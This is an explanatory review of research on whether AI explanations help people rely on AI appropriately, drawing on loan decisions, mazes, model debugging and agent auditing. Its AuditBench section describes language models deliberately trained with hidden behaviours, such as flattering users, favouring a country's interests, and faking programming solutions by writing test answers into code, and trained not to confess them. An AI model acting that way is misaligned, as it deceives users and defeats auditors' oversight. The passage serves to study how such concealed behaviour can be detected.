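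What people say about their reliance on an AI is also a poor guide to what they do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much participants said they relied on an AI and how often they followed its advice, so stated reliance accounts for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. How often people follow advice also doesn't show whether they follow it when it is right. Ratings can still help a bank find out whether its officers would bother to open an explanation.

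### Two measures of reliance

Even a behavioural measure can obscure an explanation's effect if it combines cases where the advice was right with cases where it was wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The study found no evidence that explanations made participants better at telling right advice from wrong.

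Schemmer and colleagues proposed two separate measures, which both need an initial judgment:

first share = cases where the user switches to the right advice ÷ cases where she was wrong at first and the advice was right

second share = cases where the user keeps her right answer ÷ cases where she was right at first and the advice was wrong

They call these relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Both are 1 for a perfect user. Low relative AI reliance means that the user ignores good advice, and low relative self-reliance means that she follows wrong advice, which is over-reliance. The measures leave out cases where the user and the model agreed from the start, because if an officer had already decided to refuse and then reads "refuse", we can't tell whether she relied on the model.

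In their hotel experiment, about 100 people saw only the model's advice, and about 100 also saw the words that LIME identified as having influenced it most. The first share was 30% without explanations and 39% with them. The second was 72% without them and 69% with them. The researchers treat this as no significant change, though their statistics are also compatible with a fall of about ten points. Average trust in the AI was nearly the same in both groups (4.45 and 4.40 out of 7), so trust ratings alone would not have revealed the change in behaviour.

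Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, point out a flaw in pooling everyone's cases to calculate these shares. Suppose Anna gets one case wrong at first and rejects the right advice, while Ben gets two wrong and accepts the right advice both times. The pooled first share is two out of three, or 67%, because Ben's two mistakes give him twice Anna's weight. Averaging their individual shares (0% and 100%) gives 50%.

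They used this method in a trial where 274 people identified birds. The second share averaged 89% in the AI-only control and 73% among people who saw similar birds with the important parts highlighted. The shares can't be calculated for anyone who never disagreed with the AI, so the researchers gave those people 50% on both. This lowers any average above 50%, so it would be safer to leave them out and report how many there were.

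### The same explanation at two branches

An invented trial shows why both shares matter. Loan officers at two branches each judge 100 old loans before seeing the model's advice, with these results:

| Initial result | First branch | Second branch |
|---|---|---|
| Officer and model both right | 60 | 45 |
| Only the model right | 20 | 15 |
| Only the officer right | 10 | 25 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 15 |

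Without the model, the officers are right on 70 loans at each branch. The model is right on 80 at the first and 60 at the second, perhaps because the second serves many seasonal workers, about whom the officers have more information than the model does.

With AI-only advice, the first share is 0.7 and the second 0.5. The explanation raises the first to 0.9 and lowers the second to 0.2. If nothing changes where the officer and the model agree, the number of correct final decisions is

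both right + first share × only the model right + second share × only the officer right

| | First branch | Second branch |
|---|---|---|
| AI-only advice | 60 + 0.7 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 79 | 45 + 0.7 × 15 + 0.5 × 25 = 68 |
| Advice with explanation | 60 + 0.9 × 20 + 0.2 × 10 = 80 | 45 + 0.9 × 15 + 0.2 × 25 = 63.5 |

The explanation makes officers follow the model more often, whether it is right or wrong. This gains four correct decisions and loses three at the first branch, but gains three and loses seven and a half at the second. The explanation improves accuracy only where the cases that only the model gets right outnumber those that only the officer gets right by more than 1.5 to 1. It is barely usable at the first branch, where officers now do as well as the model would alone, while officers at the second branch would do best without any advice.

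The assumption about agreement could easily fail. An officer who was right to approve a loan might change her mind if the model agreed for a reason that looked absurd. If this happened in 2 of the 60 cases at the first branch, accuracy would fall to 78, below the AI-only figure. An absurd reason could also expose a mistake that the officer and the model had both made. The trial records every final answer, so the bank can count these changes instead of assuming there are none.

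The example also assumes that the two shares are the same at both branches. Officers who often catch the model's mistakes may learn to resist it, and officers at the second branch would have more chances to catch them. The bank can use the formula to estimate the effect at the second branch, but it should run at least a small trial there before introducing the explanation.

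## What trials with users have found

Dozens of trials have compared people who saw an AI's advice with people who also saw an explanation of it. On average, the explanation made almost no difference to how often people were right. Explanations clearly helped in a few trials and did harm in others, and the differences between these trials suggest when an explanation is likely to be usable.

### The average effect

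Haag pooled 33 studies, from 27 articles, in which people classified cases and each answer was right or wrong. He left out studies where people only predicted the model's output. To compare results across tasks, he used standardised differences, which divide the gap between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation of individual scores.

| Comparison | Participants | Standardised difference | 95% interval |
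|---|---|---|---|
| Advice with explanation against no AI | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Advice with explanation against AI-only control | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

Suppose a bank's loan officers judge 70% of loans correctly on average, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. A difference of 0.52 standard deviations would raise the average to about 75%. A difference of 0.09 would raise it by 0.9 points, or one more correct decision in about 110 loans. With that smaller difference, the average officer with explanations would do better than about 54% of officers who had only the advice, where 50% would mean no difference. To detect an effect this small, a trial would need about 1,500 people in each group for a one-sided test, or nearly 2,000 for the more usual two-sided test, which can also detect harm. None of the laboratory trials described below came close to that size,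 so a finding of "no significant difference" in any one of them is weak evidence that the explanation had no effect.

The true average may be smaller still, because studies with weaker methods reported larger benefits. In studies with a low risk of bias, the benefit of adding explanations to AI advice was 0.05, which could easily be due to chance. It was 0.11 in studies that raised some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Typical faults were failing to describe how participants were assigned to groups and dropping some of them afterwards. Without the high-risk studies, the pooled benefit falls to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15.

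The type of explanation made no significant difference. The estimated effects were 0.11 for attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations. The interval for counterfactual explanations runs from −0.26 to 0.21, so they could still be moderately helpful or harmful. Haag suggests that an explanation's fit with the task matters instead, as cognitive fit theory would predict.

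He also concludes that the effect of explanations depends heavily on circumstances, but his figures only partly support this. Five of his 68 comparisons with AI-only advice were outliers. Without them, the share of variation between results not explained by chance fell from 50% to 15%, and the pooled effect was 0.10. Most of the trials are therefore consistent with roughly the same small benefit.

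### People and AI together

A stricter standard than beating the AI-only control is synergy, which means that a person with an AI does better than either would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did better than people alone, with an effect size of 0.64, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, with an effect size of 0.23.

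Much depended on who was better to begin with. Where people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was more accurate, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One experiment that used the same procedure for different tasks shows both patterns:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
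| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues think people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer, while people who are bad at the task overrule the AI in the wrong cases.

AI explanations had no significant effect on either measure, and the researchers suggested that the field pay less attention to them. This finding comes from comparing different experiments, so it is weaker evidence than Haag's comparisons within trials. Synergy is also not always the relevant standard. If the law requires a person to make the decision, a bank cannot use the AI alone, and the relevant comparison is with the AI-only control.

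### Explanations as a reason to agree

One possible reason for the disappointing average is that people treat an explanation as a reason to agree with the AI, whatever the explanation contains. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this with 1,626 people. They suspected that earlier successes were misleading because the AI had been much more accurate than the participants, so anything that made people agree with it would raise their scores. They therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people.

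Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from an American law school entrance test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Everyone learned the right answer after each case. In the review tasks, participants earned an extra bonus for scoring above 90%, a score they could not reach by copying the AI.

The control group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, which for the reviews meant highlighting the words that LIME had identified as most influential. On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, compared with 89% for those who saw the AI's answer and confidence and 88% for those who also saw highlighted words. No form of explanation did significantly better than showing only the answer and confidence on any of the three tasks.

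Two opposite effects cancelled out in these averages. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, though, explanations raised accuracy when the AI was wrong. Most people could get those cases right by themselves, and the researchers suspect that seeing such obvious mistakes taught participants to ignore the AI.

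Bansal and colleagues also tested an AI that, when its confidence was low, highlighted words supporting the other answer as well as its own. People agreed with it less often in those cases, as intended, but they were not significantly more accurate, perhaps because someone who doubts the AI still has to find the right answer. Tim Miller has since proposed "evaluative AI", which gives evidence for and against each option without recommending one. Bansal and colleagues' AI always made a recommendation, so their result does not rule out that Miller's approach would help.

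Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered hard questions alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing its explanation. They were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% with the answer and 48.8% with the explanation, but their confidence rose significantly at the last step. Everyone had already answered twice before seeing the explanation, so some may have been reluctant to change their answer again.

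### Whether feedback makes explanations work

Another account is that most trials give people no chance to learn how useful an explanation is. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had pooled. A typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no outcome feedback, so participants never found out when the AI had misled them. Only ten of the papers included feedback.

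Among results where the AI explained itself, synergy differed sharply:

| | Results | Synergy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

When the AI gave no explanation, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations increase synergy only when feedback lets people learn how reliable the AI is.

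The comparison cannot establish this, because none of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. The trials with feedback may have differed in other ways that favoured synergy. The 24 results came from at most five papers, including one by Bansal and colleagues, who deliberately matched the AI's accuracy to people's. Participants in that trial outperformed both the AI and unaided people whether or not they saw explanations. Its results therefore count as positive synergy for explanations with feedback, although the explanations added nothing. The pattern held when Berger and colleagues adjusted for other study characteristics one at a time, but with so few papers, such adjustments cannot separate the effect of feedback from the effects of everything else the trials had in common.

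An experiment outside this collection did vary both. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) measured how far people moved from their own estimate towards the AI's:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |AI's estimate − first estimate|

If an officer puts an applicant's chance of repaying at 60%, sees the AI's estimate of 80%, and settles on 70%, the officer has given the AI's estimate a weight of 0.5. Feedback clearly raised this weight in both experiments. Explanations had a modest effect that disappeared under some methods of calculation. This is good evidence that feedback changes how much people rely on an AI, but a higher weight is an improvement only when the AI's estimate is better than the person's.

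Banks would struggle to provide such feedback. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Berger and colleagues note that delayed or noisy feedback hinders learning.

### Showing people the formula

Explanations can also do harm by distracting people from the case they are judging. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, found this in a series of preregistered experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model.

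The model was a formula that predicted an apartment's price by adding up amounts such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. The researchers showed the formula to some participants and hid it from others. It used either two input variables or eight. Everybody saw the same apartments and predicted prices, so any difference between groups had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

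People who saw the two-variable formula were best at predicting the model's output, but this did not help them estimate prices. On ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the eight-variable model's predictions, although both groups would have done better on average by copying the model's predictions.

The last apartment in the first experiment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula did not adjust for this unusual combination, so it added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms and priced the apartment far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

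Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected either that the visible numbers had distracted people from the strange layout or that the procedure had caused the problem. Participants had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own estimate, so those who knew the formula might have guessed high and then stayed close to that guess. The fourth experiment dropped the guessing step, and showing the formula still made estimates worse, which favours the first explanation.

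Some participants in that experiment also saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They corrected the model more than participants who saw no warning, and being able to see the formula no longer made a significant difference. The warning improved their judgment more than the formula did, even though the formula was a complete and faithful description of the model.

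### Making an answer cheaper to check

The clearest successes come from tasks where an explanation makes it much easier to check the answer. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people decide, perhaps without noticing, whether checking is worth the effort. In its simplest form, their account predicts that someone will check the AI's answer when

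chance that the AI is wrong × value of catching the mistake > effort of checking

Users need only as much effort as the easiest available method takes, which might be studying the explanation or solving the problem from scratch. An explanation therefore changes their behaviour only if studying it is much easier than doing the task.

In one trial, 340 people had to choose which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Half of the participants also saw its route highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake. The mazes measured 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares.

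In the small and medium mazes, highlighting the route made no difference to over-reliance. In the large ones it reduced over-reliance, and people chose the right exit more often. The researchers had expected a benefit in the medium mazes as well, so an explanation apparently has to reduce effort by a lot before it reduces over-reliance.

In further experiments, over-reliance fell more when the explanation was easier to follow, such as a highlighted route instead of written directions like "left, up, right, up". It also fell when the researchers paid more for correct answers. These results fit poorly with the idea that people accept any explanation out of habit.

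Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. They compare this to mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Attributions usually don't let people verify the answer. If a model labels a review as fake and highlights the word "amazing", the reader learns what influenced the model but not whether the review is fake.

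One analysis sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In the five where it did, people with explanations always outperformed both the AI alone and unaided people. In the 24 where it did not, they outperformed both in only three, and in all three, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation also outperformed both.

The split is clean enough to raise some doubt. Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification when the results were already public, and they could have classified a borderline case either way. They accept that verifiability is a matter of degree, which a table of ticks and crosses does not capture. The maze experiments are stronger evidence because the researchers controlled how easy checking was.

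Fok and Weld say that faithfulness, or whether an explanation reflects how the AI reached its answer, is largely irrelevant to this kind of decision. A route through a maze, for example, is useful whether or not the AI found the exit by following it. If they are right, this is an uncomfortable conclusion for interpretability research. They exclude other uses, such as debugging a model, where it is essential to know what the model really does.

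Some people read the explanation instead of checking the answer. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked participants' eyes as they decided whether to accept an AI's changes to a shift plan. When the AI gave an explanation, they looked more at the explanation and less at the plan. They said they valued the explanations, but the explanations did not significantly change how often they accepted the AI's changes or how confident they were. Three participants never noticed the explanations.

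### Making people think first

If people skim explanations, a designer can try to slow them down. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested ways of doing this, which they called cognitive forcing, such as making people wait before the explanation appeared. Participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance but also made people follow correct advice less often. Such general caution raises accuracy only where people often catch the model's mistakes, as at the second of the two invented branches.

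Asking people for their own answer first may make them look properly at each case. In the third apartment experiment, participants estimated every price before they learned that there would be a model. Those who later saw the model's formula corrected its prices for the strange apartments as well as everyone else did.

A bank could go further and combine its officers' judgments with the AI's without ever showing them the advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) re-analysed data from 1,423 people in 16 groups that had received advice with explanations, and compared their accuracy with that of a method that combines independent human and AI judgments. The independent method was more accurate in 11 of the 16 comparisons. It did worse only on some of the tests with fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right 51.1% of the time and so had almost nothing to contribute. People given an explanation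 can therefore be more accurate than the AI-only control and still less accurate than the independent method. A trial could check for this by including a group that never sees the advice and combining its judgments with the AI's.

### Explanations written by language models

Most trials so far have used highlighted words, formulas or simulated explanations. Language models might make the problem of persuasion worse, because they can write fluent arguments for any answer, including a wrong one.

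*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) varied how persuasive the explanations of an AI's predictions were. Explanations made people rely more on the predictions but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. The AI was fairly accurate, so relying on it more should have helped. But people who saw only the prediction already followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong, and explanations could weaken that judgment. Fewer people outperformed the AI when they read persuasive explanations than when they read neutral ones or none.

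An explanation's effect on users seems to depend on what accompanies it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered questions with a language model's help. Explanations increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike. People relied less on wrong answers when the response cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Both give the reader something to check, but developers can't realistically make a model contradict itself whenever it is wrong.

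*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is the largest collection of evidence on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or images. AI agents found and read the studies and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with generative AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, by 0.35. The pattern is similar for older systems, even though the collection of studies on those systems hardly overlaps with this one. The evidence on generative AI appears at first to favour explanations.

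Studies in which the AI gave an explanation showed larger gains over people working alone. But this comparison has no AI-only control, and the systems that gave explanations may also have been better. The researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory, and they tested many study characteristics without correcting for the number of tests. The finding supports running more trials with an AI-only control but does not yet overturn Haag's result.

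### How the accounts compare

The trials show that some of these accounts are incomplete. If explanations failed only because they were unfaithful or badly chosen, better ones should have succeeded. For the review tasks, Bansal and colleagues had a team member pick the most convincing phrases by hand, but people did no better with these than with LIME's highlights.

Persuasion explains why people followed wrong advice about beer reviews. It does not explain why seeing the model's formula brought people's estimates no closer to the model's price for ordinary apartments, or why highlighting a route made people less likely to follow wrong advice in large mazes. Distraction could explain the results for the strange apartments, but probably not those for the beer reviews, since a few highlighted words in a short review should not overwhelm anybody.

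Feedback seems neither sufficient nor always necessary for explanations to help. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every case, and participants still did no better with explanations than with the AI's confidence alone. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave none during the main part of their experiment, and explanations helped. Their participants had received feedback in a practice round, though, so people may need to see once what a wrong explanation looks like.

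The effort of checking explains more of the results than any other factor. Judging a review took around 17 seconds, so highlighted words could save little time. Being easy to verify is also not enough to make an explanation useful. The highlighted routes in the small mazes were as easy to verify as those in the large mazes, but people could find the exit just as easily without them.

Some explanations are quick to read but give no sign of whether the answer is right, so low effort alone does not make an explanation useful. In the logic task, Bansal and colleagues wrote a supporting argument for each possible answer, all in the same tone and at the same length. A reader had to work through the problem to tell a good argument from a bad one. In the mazes, by contrast, a wrong answer came with a line that visibly crossed a wall.

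In a loan decision, no attribution can let the officer verify that an applicant will repay, because that hasn't happened yet. But she can check the applicant's data, and she can use an explanation that cites income or a missed payment to find the record to check. By this reasoning, explanations should help her catch a mistyped income more than they help her judge risk.

In "Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability", people estimated apartment prices with help from a model. When an apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, people who could see the model's formula were worse at correcting its estimate, and they needed a warning that the apartment was unusual. Such an apartment resembles a typing error, so the finding may apply to data-entry mistakes. If a clerk types an applicant's income as 4,000 instead of 40,000, "income was the main reason for the refusal" may be less useful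 than "this income is unusually low for a full-time job, so check it against the payslip".

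## Giving findings to developers and auditors

A loan officer needs to know whether one decision is right. The engineer who maintains the model needs to know what is wrong with it, and an auditor has to decide whether anyone should be using it. Engineers and auditors know how models work and can often rerun the model on altered inputs. Even so, in experiments technical readers misread explanations too, and tools that extract true information from a model often fail to help the people investigating it.

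### Data scientists and their charts

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that used 1994 US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000. The researchers had first tampered with the data. For example, they replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average age, which is a common way to fill in missing values. This made the model's predictions jump at exactly 38.

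Some participants examined the model with SHAP, and others had a generalised additive model, which a person can read directly because it adds up a separate curve for each input variable. Each participant answered questions that touched on six problems. On average they noticed 2.5, a generous count because the researchers included any sign of confusion or suspicion. Only four of the 11 noticed anything odd about age 38. One who saw the jump wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

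The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data and tools. For some participants, they rearranged the names of the input variables on the charts so that the least important appeared the most important. These participants had less confidence that the model was reasonable, but they considered it just as ready for deployment. Across all groups, about two-thirds rated the model favourably for deployment. Only 5.6% could accurately describe what the scores meant in an explanation of a single case, and more than half did not understand them at all.

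People with more machine-learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. People read the additive model's charts more accurately than SHAP's. But everyone had one of the two tools, so the results don't show whether people would have done better or worse without one. Their answers about deployment also had no real consequences, and an engineer with a real customer might have looked more carefully.

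### Looking for a fault nobody has named

Engineers often use attributions to catch models that get the right answers for the wrong reasons, such as one that detected hip fractures partly from the type of X-ray scanner. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) built a model with this kind of fault by putting every bird in the training photographs in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The model could tell empty skies from empty forests 97% of the time, and attribution maps correctly highlighted the backgrounds.

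Maps highlighting the parts of an image that influenced a classifier did not reliably change people's decisions about whether to recommend it. In one study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers and rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend each model. With two kinds of map, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for one that relied on image backgrounds. With a third kind, integrated gradients, the median was 3 for both. Most participants noticed that the faulty model's maps did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended it anyway.

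Participants firmly rejected a model trained on wrong labels because of its predictions, not its maps. The maps could hardly have helped, since a photograph's map looked much the same whether the researchers had trained the model with the photograph's correct label or a wrong one.

Backgrounds are easy to check once somebody suspects them. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), the researchers asked what happens when nobody does. They trained models to rely on a small text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and confirmed the reliance with a simple measure:

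spurious score = images that the model moves into the class when the signal is added ÷ images that it had placed in other classes

A model counted as faulty above 0.85 and as sound below 0.1. Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a model, rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 to 5. The researchers warned some of them about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
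|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Attribution maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method worked for people who had no warning, and that only named concepts worked for people who had one. Their figures are slightly more favourable to explanations. Without a warning, people who saw maps or named concepts rated the faulty model a point lower than the sound one, while people who saw only predictions did not. But the faulty model's rating was still a 3, which means undecided, and an undecided reviewer may well let the model through.

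The maps could also wrongly suggest that a model relied on the tag. When the researchers added the tag to images and gave them to a model that did not rely on it, the maps still resembled those of a model that did. Their similarity ranged from 0.45 to 0.73, where 1 means identical and two random images score close to 0. Guided Backpropagation produced the most misleading maps, which fits its earlier resemblance to an edge detector, since a tag has sharp edges whether or not the model uses it. An engineer who sees a bright tag on a map should add the tag to other images and check whether the predictions change.

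*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some methods may detect unknown spurious correlations. But it scores the methods themselves, and engineers can miss a clue that an explanation contains. What they find also depends heavily on which cases they examine. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) points out that most evaluations ignore how quickly people can find a bug, although choosing the right cases to show them is crucial. If only one X-ray in 500 has a hospital's tag, an engineer who looks at explanations for 50 random X-rays has about a 10% chance of seeing the tag.

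### Why practitioners don't adopt the tools

Many engineers have difficulty before they reach the stage of interpreting a chart. Ashtari and colleagues (2023), in *From Discovery to Adoption*, studied 18 practitioners who worked with text data at a large technology company. Their tasks varied, but their difficulties were nearly identical: they struggled to turn a worry about a model into a question that a tool could answer, their investigations depended on other people, and their teams had no standard way of working. After showing early designs to seven practitioners, the researchers described even self-declared experts as "perpetual intermediates" who would benefit from regular teaching during their work.

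However, teaching can have the wrong effect. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) had people correct the highlighted words in an AI's explanations of fake hotel reviews, hoping to teach them when to trust its advice. In their study of 234 people, the exercise made participants rely on the AI less without improving their judgment of when it was right. The participants were users of advice, not engineers, but a course that mainly shows engineers a tool's failures might also make them use it less.

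Attribution tools are now routine, at least in finance, though in 2026 Orgad and colleagues still listed the expertise that interpretability methods require as a barrier. The bigger change is that engineers now have to debug large language models, and AI agents can do some of the investigating. An agent can read thousands of descriptions of internal features, so it might seem well suited to using them.

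### An AI agent as the auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to test which tools help an AI agent find behaviour that a model conceals. They trained 56 copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or faking solutions to impossible programming problems by writing the tests' expected answers into the code. For each behaviour, two copies learned it from sample conversations and two from invented documents describing it. In each pair, one copy was trained more strongly than the other not to confess.

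The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the suspect model and usually had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if another language model judged that at least one guess was correct. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

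| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with a helper writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three methods without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
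| Altering the model's internals to make it more honest | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools uses the model's internals. The five that read or alter those internals, including sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, gave smaller and uneven gains. They raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. They made almost no difference for models that had learned from conversations and had the same weaker training. They lowered success by between three and four percentage points for all the models with the stronger training.

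Interpretability tools could help a great deal in individual cases. One model was quietly sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with it. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent succeeded in 8 runs, because internal features about regulation and criticism of governments led it to ask about AI policy. With an activation oracle, it succeeded in 14. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two prompting tools, so an auditor would not have needed access to the model's internals even in this case.

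Informative tools failed partly because the agent often didn't use them. In two-thirds of the runs that offered raw-text continuation without a helper, the agent never tried it. It also used tools poorly, for instance by choosing opening words that the model would probably have written anyway.

Some tools distracted the agent. When it had read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did without them, and in half of these runs it pursued ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Models altered to be more honest reported faults they did not have, and the agent investigated those faults.

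Even when the evidence was accurate and close to the model's secret, the agent could not always use it to reach the right idea. For the model that faked programming solutions, the sparse autoencoder found internal features related to the input and output formats of programming contests. The agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code, and never checked whether the model was writing the test answers into its code.

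These success rates matter to an auditor who finds nothing. Suppose she thinks there is a one in five chance that a model hides something, and that follow-up tests would expose any wrong guess. If her method finds hidden behaviour 58% of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to

(0.2 × 0.42) ÷ (0.2 × 0.42 + 0.8) = 9.5%

On the hardest group of models, the tools' average success rate was 22.2%. At that rate, a clean result would lower the chance only to about 16%. If an audit report lists tools but not their detection rates, readers can't tell these situations apart.

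The exact figures should not be applied to other audits. The researchers planted the behaviours by narrow training, which may leave traces that are easier to find than those of behaviour that develops by itself. All the main results come from one underlying model, and a stronger agent might have learned more from the same clues. The researchers had good reason to use agents, since human auditors are scarce and cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer, but the study therefore measures what Claude Haiku 4.5 can do with a tool. Human auditors might get different results. A programmer who read about contest formats might have thought of faked tests at once, but she might also have given up on the sparse autoencoder after an hour.

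### Predicting what an edit will do

Karvonen and colleagues used a system called CHIVE to trace odd behaviour in real conversations to details of the prompt. The system studies behaviour that was not planted. With it, they found that the names "max" and "min" caused most of Gemma's errors about the range of a random number.

Those experiments also provide questions with known answers for testing simulatability. An AI agent reads the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimates the probability that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. In the range example, the proposed edit renamed "max" and "min", and the correct answer was that this would make a difference. The researchers avoided borderline cases by using only edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points or by no more than 15.

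If a tool explains the behaviour, an agent that has the tool should predict better than one that sees only the conversation. The researchers tested three tools that read Gemma's internals on 1,294 of these prediction questions. Each score below is the probability that the agent rates a randomly chosen edit that matters above a randomly chosen edit that doesn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

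| Agent | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the agents, and two tools clearly worsened Gemini's performance. The result was the same for a second target model. More tool calls made no difference, and neither did an overnight run in which another AI kept rewriting the instructions for using the tools.

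The agents did take the output into account. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus changed its answer on 13% of the questions, mostly to "this edit won't matter". Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that did matter and rose from 74% to 81% on those that did not. The descriptions it read explicitly stated a cause for only three (0.6%) of 479 edits that changed the behaviour. Vaguer hints were more common, but the agent could have got nearly all the information in them from the conversation.

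A plausible description can mislead. In one case, a user asked what goals people set on Twitch, a video-streaming site, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned many famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the agent investigating the error concluded that changing the default would make no difference. When it worked without the descriptions, the agent had noticed that the name appeared only in that setting.

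The researchers also trained models to explain their own behaviour in words. The same explanations helped weak AI readers predict the models' behaviour but misled strong readers, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

Similar tools did better in tests with planted behaviour because a planted secret tends to show up as something that does not belong, such as a word that is active inside the model but appears nowhere in the conversation. In CHIVE's cases, the cause is already in the prompt, and the difficulty is telling which of many visible details mattered. This suggests that tools for reading a model's internals are better suited to detecting that something is there than to explaining why the model gave a particular response.

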